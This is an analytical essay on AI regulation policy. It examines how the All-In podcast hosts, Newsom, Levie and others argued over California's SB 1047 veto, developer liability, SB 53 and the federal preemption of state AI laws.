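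Elon Musk, who is part of the hosts' circle and has been a guest at the All-In summit more than once, came out in favour of SB 1047 on 26 August, two days before the Assembly vote. He cited the risk to the public (Hetzner 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). Musk was connected to the bill's sponsors through Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and also advised Musk's AI company, xAI. But xAI was building large models, so it would probably have had to meet the duties he was supporting.

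## The veto, the liability argument and the hosts' later comments

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Earlier that month, he told the audience at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

### Newsom's reasons

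In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks. He thought this would miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought the bill would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

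He was right that the bill left out small models. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a large chatbot. That is a reason to pass a second law for small models, but it does little to justify leaving large ones unregulated.

His point about uses is weaker, at least for the harms the bill addressed. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is probably at home, which is not ordinarily a high-risk setting. The danger comes from what the model can do. The bill's duties also applied to the model as a whole, so a developer would not have had to run new tests each time a customer used it for a low-risk task such as drafting an email.

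*Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Newsom's real reason was not that the bill was too weak, though some people read his remark about small models that way. This seems right, since he also worried about holding back innovation. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi answered the veto message line by line and wrote that the safeguards it mentions mostly amounted to having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it. That fairly describes the safety protocol, though the bill also barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

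Friedberg had complained in May that the drafts would not make sense in 12 months, and Newsom similarly wrote that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. Newsom did not repeat Friedberg's claim that the government would audit models and approve them before release.

Newsom disagreed with Altman about state regulation. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He also disagreed with Calacanis, who had liked the idea of a very high cost threshold because it would spare start-ups. A law that met Newsom's objection would have to cover some smaller models, and possibly some of the companies the hosts invest in.

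Newsom announced that a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li would help develop new safeguards. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had vocally opposed the bill and that her start-up had raised $230 million. In its June 2025 report, the group nevertheless recommended more transparency from frontier developers, and Wiener drew on the report for SB 53.

### How the hosts and others reacted

Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, opened with "We won!" and said that open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realised. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* describes a "Veto Party" where many start-up founders were genuinely concerned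 about the bill's effect on open source, so the worry was not just a talking point for investors.

Calacanis covered the veto on his own show, This Week in Startups, on 1 October. According to the episode's chapter list, he and his co-host Alex Wilhelm spent about 15 minutes on the bill, discussing its impact, AI regulation in California, industry leaders' reactions and open source. The chapter titles don't show whether he welcomed the veto.

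No reaction to the veto from All-In itself has surfaced. The most likely place for one is the episode of about 4 October, the first after Newsom's decision. The All-In (2024) notes for the 11 October episode list hurricanes, a Nobel prize, the Google antitrust case and the presidential election, but nothing about SB 1047.

### The December 2024 episode with Aaron Levie

The bill came up around 20 December 2024 in the All-In episode *DOGE kills its first bill, Zuck vs OpenAI, Google’s AI comeback*. The guest was Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box. Sacks, whom Trump had recently picked as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was absent. Friedberg asked Levie how he had reacted to the Biden administration's proposals for regulating AI. He added that California "had its bill", which he recalled as specifying the number of parameters in a model.

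#### Parameters and operations

Friedberg's recollection was wrong. SB 1047's threshold was always based on the number of operations used in training, not the number of parameters alone, and operations also depend on the amount of training data. For instance, the bill would have covered a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens, but not one with 1 trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, which takes only 6×10^25 operations.

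This is a small mistake, since the bill did sort models by scale. Friedberg may have been thinking of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included "at least tens of billions of parameters" in its definition of a powerful model. He had just asked about that administration's proposals, and in May he had discussed state and federal plans together.

#### Levie's objections

Levie said he had opposed SB 1047. He thought companies would suffer if every state took a different approach, and he disliked what he saw as the bill's underlying philosophy, that AI progress was inherently risky. He asked whether Mark Zuckerberg would still want to release the next version of Llama if it meant taking on so much risk. Five or six companies were competing hard, and Levie wanted them to move as fast as possible. He did not want them to need "a whole council" before each release for fear that the government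 would sue for hundreds of millions of dollars "if one person does something wrong with the model".

He also said that the bill had "ratcheted up" the consequences for developers. The August amendments reduced those consequences by removing the perjury clause and limiting the largest fines to cases of harm or imminent danger, so he was wrong if he meant that the bill became harsher from draft to draft.

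His figure of hundreds of millions of dollars was too high for a first fine on almost any model of the time. If Meta had trained the next Llama, his own example, with ten times as many operations as Llama 3.1 405B, or about 3.8×10^26, the computing would have cost about $790 million at typical 2024 chip rental prices. The maximum fine would then have been $79 million for a first violation and about $240 million for a later one. A first fine could have reached $200 million only if the training had cost $2 billion.

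One person's misuse would not have been enough either. The Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer itself had broken the law, for example by failing to take reasonable care, and that this violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Levie was partly right, though. The fines did not require a full "critical harm", so a violation that led to a single death or theft could have been enough.

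His worry about incremental updates also had some basis. The bill's testing duties covered some modified versions of a model, and a company that updates its model every few weeks would have wanted to know how much earlier testing it could reuse. But developers would have written their own testing procedures, so they could have planned lighter tests for minor changes.

None of the hosts questioned Levie's account. Calacanis moved on to cryptocurrency.

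### What the bill added to negligence law

AI developers could already be liable for negligence. An injured person who sues a developer generally has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and caused the injury as a result. The standard of care for AI is unsettled because the industry is new. Causation is also hard to prove when a criminal misuses a model, since courts often hold only the criminal responsible unless the crime was foreseeable.

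SB 1047 would have made both questions easier for the state. It said outright that developers of covered models had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, including harms that other people caused with the model's help. It also told courts what to consider:

- how good the developer's safety protocol was
- whether the developer had followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models
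- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

The required test records and audits would have supplied much of the evidence.

SB 1047 would also have made a large change to when developers could be sued. A negligence claim for compensation has to wait until someone suffers a loss, but the bill would have let the Attorney General sue as soon as a developer broke one of its duties.

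If a hacker used a covered model to shut down a power grid and caused $600 million of damage, the Attorney General would have to show three things to hold the developer liable: that the model materially enabled the attack, that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and that better care would probably have prevented the damage. A developer that had tested for this kind of attack and matched its competitors' safeguards would have a good defence, while one that had skipped the tests could face a fine, plus damages that might run to hundreds of millions of dollars.

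So Levie's figure is realistic for damages after a disaster, but the grid's owner could already have sued for those losses under ordinary negligence law. The bill mainly made the state's case easier to prove and added the fine.

Liability also came up when the policy researcher Dean Ball debated the bill with Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of its co-sponsors, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. The worry is that a developer cannot be sure what a court will later consider reasonable, and that after a disaster any safeguard it left out will look like an obvious mistake. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to delay a useful model or keep the weights private.

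This is a real drawback, but ordinary negligence law already has it and gives developers less guidance. The bill at least specified which records and precautions would count in their favour. Wiener's reply that victims could already sue supports this point, but it also limits what he could claim for the bill. If existing law already gave developers most of the incentive they needed, the case for SB 1047 rests mainly on the testing and planning it required before anything went wrong, which is where I think its value lay.

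### The argument that the bill was too weak

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thought the bill did not go far enough. According to *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, he argued that California would have needed strict liability and punitive damages. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. For example, a demolition firm usually has to pay when its explosives damage a neighbour's house, however careful it was.

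The case for going further is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would want the developer to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But if the developer is worth only $50 billion, its expected loss is at most $50 million. Ordinary damages therefore give it a twentieth of the incentive it should have. Punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse would help make up the shortfall.

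SB 1047 allowed punitive damages only under California's usual rule, which requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so a developer that was merely careless would not have had to pay them.

The bill addressed the same problem by requiring precautions in advance. This works only if the state can tell good precautions from poor ones, whereas strict liability leaves that judgement to the developer, which usually knows more. But strict liability would be especially hard on companies that publish their models' weights, because they could not limit their liability by being careful. Levie's fear of paying for one person's misuse would have been a better objection to Weil's proposal than to Wiener's bill.

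### The October 2025 episode on state AI laws

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Wiener left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, its shutdown requirement and its compulsory audits.

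The hosts discussed the new law within days, in the All-In episode *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*. By then Sacks was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency (January 2025 to March 2026), so he was speaking about policies he was helping to make.

Calacanis accurately described SB 1047 as a more sweeping bill that would have required extensive safety tests before release, but he got SB 53 wrong. He compared it to Apple's App Store, which approves apps before customers can download them, and said, "You gotta go to the government to release a new model." SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it releases a model, but it does not require anyone's approval for the release. In May 2024, Friedberg had made much the same mistake about California's proposals.

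#### Sacks and Palihapitiya: one national rule

Sacks called SB 1047 "incredibly obtrusive", the most direct criticism of the bill that any host is known to have made on the show. He did not say which provisions he meant. He considered SB 53 less burdensome, and said that if it led only to the reporting of safety risks, it would be red tape that "wouldn't be so bad".

He mainly objected to having 50 such laws. He said that state legislatures had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year and that the states had already passed 118 AI laws. Start-ups would have to work out what to report in each state, to whom and by when. He also expected California to go further, because Wiener and his allies wanted to pass 17 more AI bills.

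The argument about start-ups does not fit SB 53 well, since few start-ups exceed the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The argument would be stronger if other states copied the law with lower thresholds.

Sacks was much more worried about a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". He gave the example of a loan officer who uses AI to judge applicants by their credit ratings and never considers race. If one racial group still fared worse, he said, both the lender and the model's developer could be liable, even though the model's answers were truthful. He predicted that developers would respond by building political bias into their models. He left out that the law requires developers to take reasonable care, so an unequal outcome alone would not make them liable.

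Colorado's law regulates AI by its use in important decisions, such as those about loans and jobs, which is close to what Newsom had said SB 1047 lacked. A version of the bill that answered his objection might therefore have bothered Sacks more than the original did.

Palihapitiya called the state laws "really, really dumb" and wanted a complete moratorium while the federal government wrote a single set of rules. He pointed to California's separate car emissions standards, which he said had left most carmakers barely breaking even or losing money. That is hard to believe, since Toyota and General Motors have earned billions of dollars a year under those standards. Calacanis disagreed about cars, saying the rules had greatly reduced California's smog.

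#### Friedberg: punish harm instead of overseeing developers

Friedberg also wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Separately, in All-In's October discussion, he complained that the state laws gave governments power to investigate companies and approve their systems instead of setting penalties for causing harm. He gave an example of what a law should say: "If your AI kills someone, you are going to jail."

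Friedberg's approach would have been harsher than SB 1047, whose final text had no criminal penalties for developers. Opponents had warned founders for much of the previous summer that the bill could send them to prison. Friedberg's approach also conflicts with Levie's objection, which was about what developers would have to pay after something went wrong. The bill's largest fines depended on harm or an imminent threat, which is fairly close to what Friedberg was asking for.

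He compared safety reporting to making every factory, even one with no nuclear material, report on its risk of a nuclear explosion. The comparison had become a poor one by October 2025, because SB 53 applied to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, whose own tests had given them reason to worry. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections in May because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons, and OpenAI had taken similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent in July.

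#### Calacanis: undecided

Calacanis said he was "torn". He liked letting states make different choices and was wary of giving more power to Washington, but he disliked how the AI laws were written. He also asked whether anyone could name something bad AI might do that existing laws did not cover, and said he could not.

Sacks had listed cyberattacks, biological threats and models acting on their own about 20 minutes earlier, and Altman had raised similar dangers on the show in May 2024. Although releasing a deadly virus is already a crime, the prospect of prison may not deter someone who wants to kill thousands of people, and it cannot deter a model acting on its own. Bills like SB 1047 and SB 53 are meant to make developers look for these dangers beforehand.

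#### The December 2025 executive order

Sacks told the other hosts that Congress had failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws that summer, partly because many Republicans were angry with the big technology companies. He expected the administration to support a single federal standard. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told Sacks to help draft a federal law to override many of them. The order criticised Colorado's law for much the same reason Sacks had given on the podcast. It could not repeal that law or SB 53, which took effect three weeks later.
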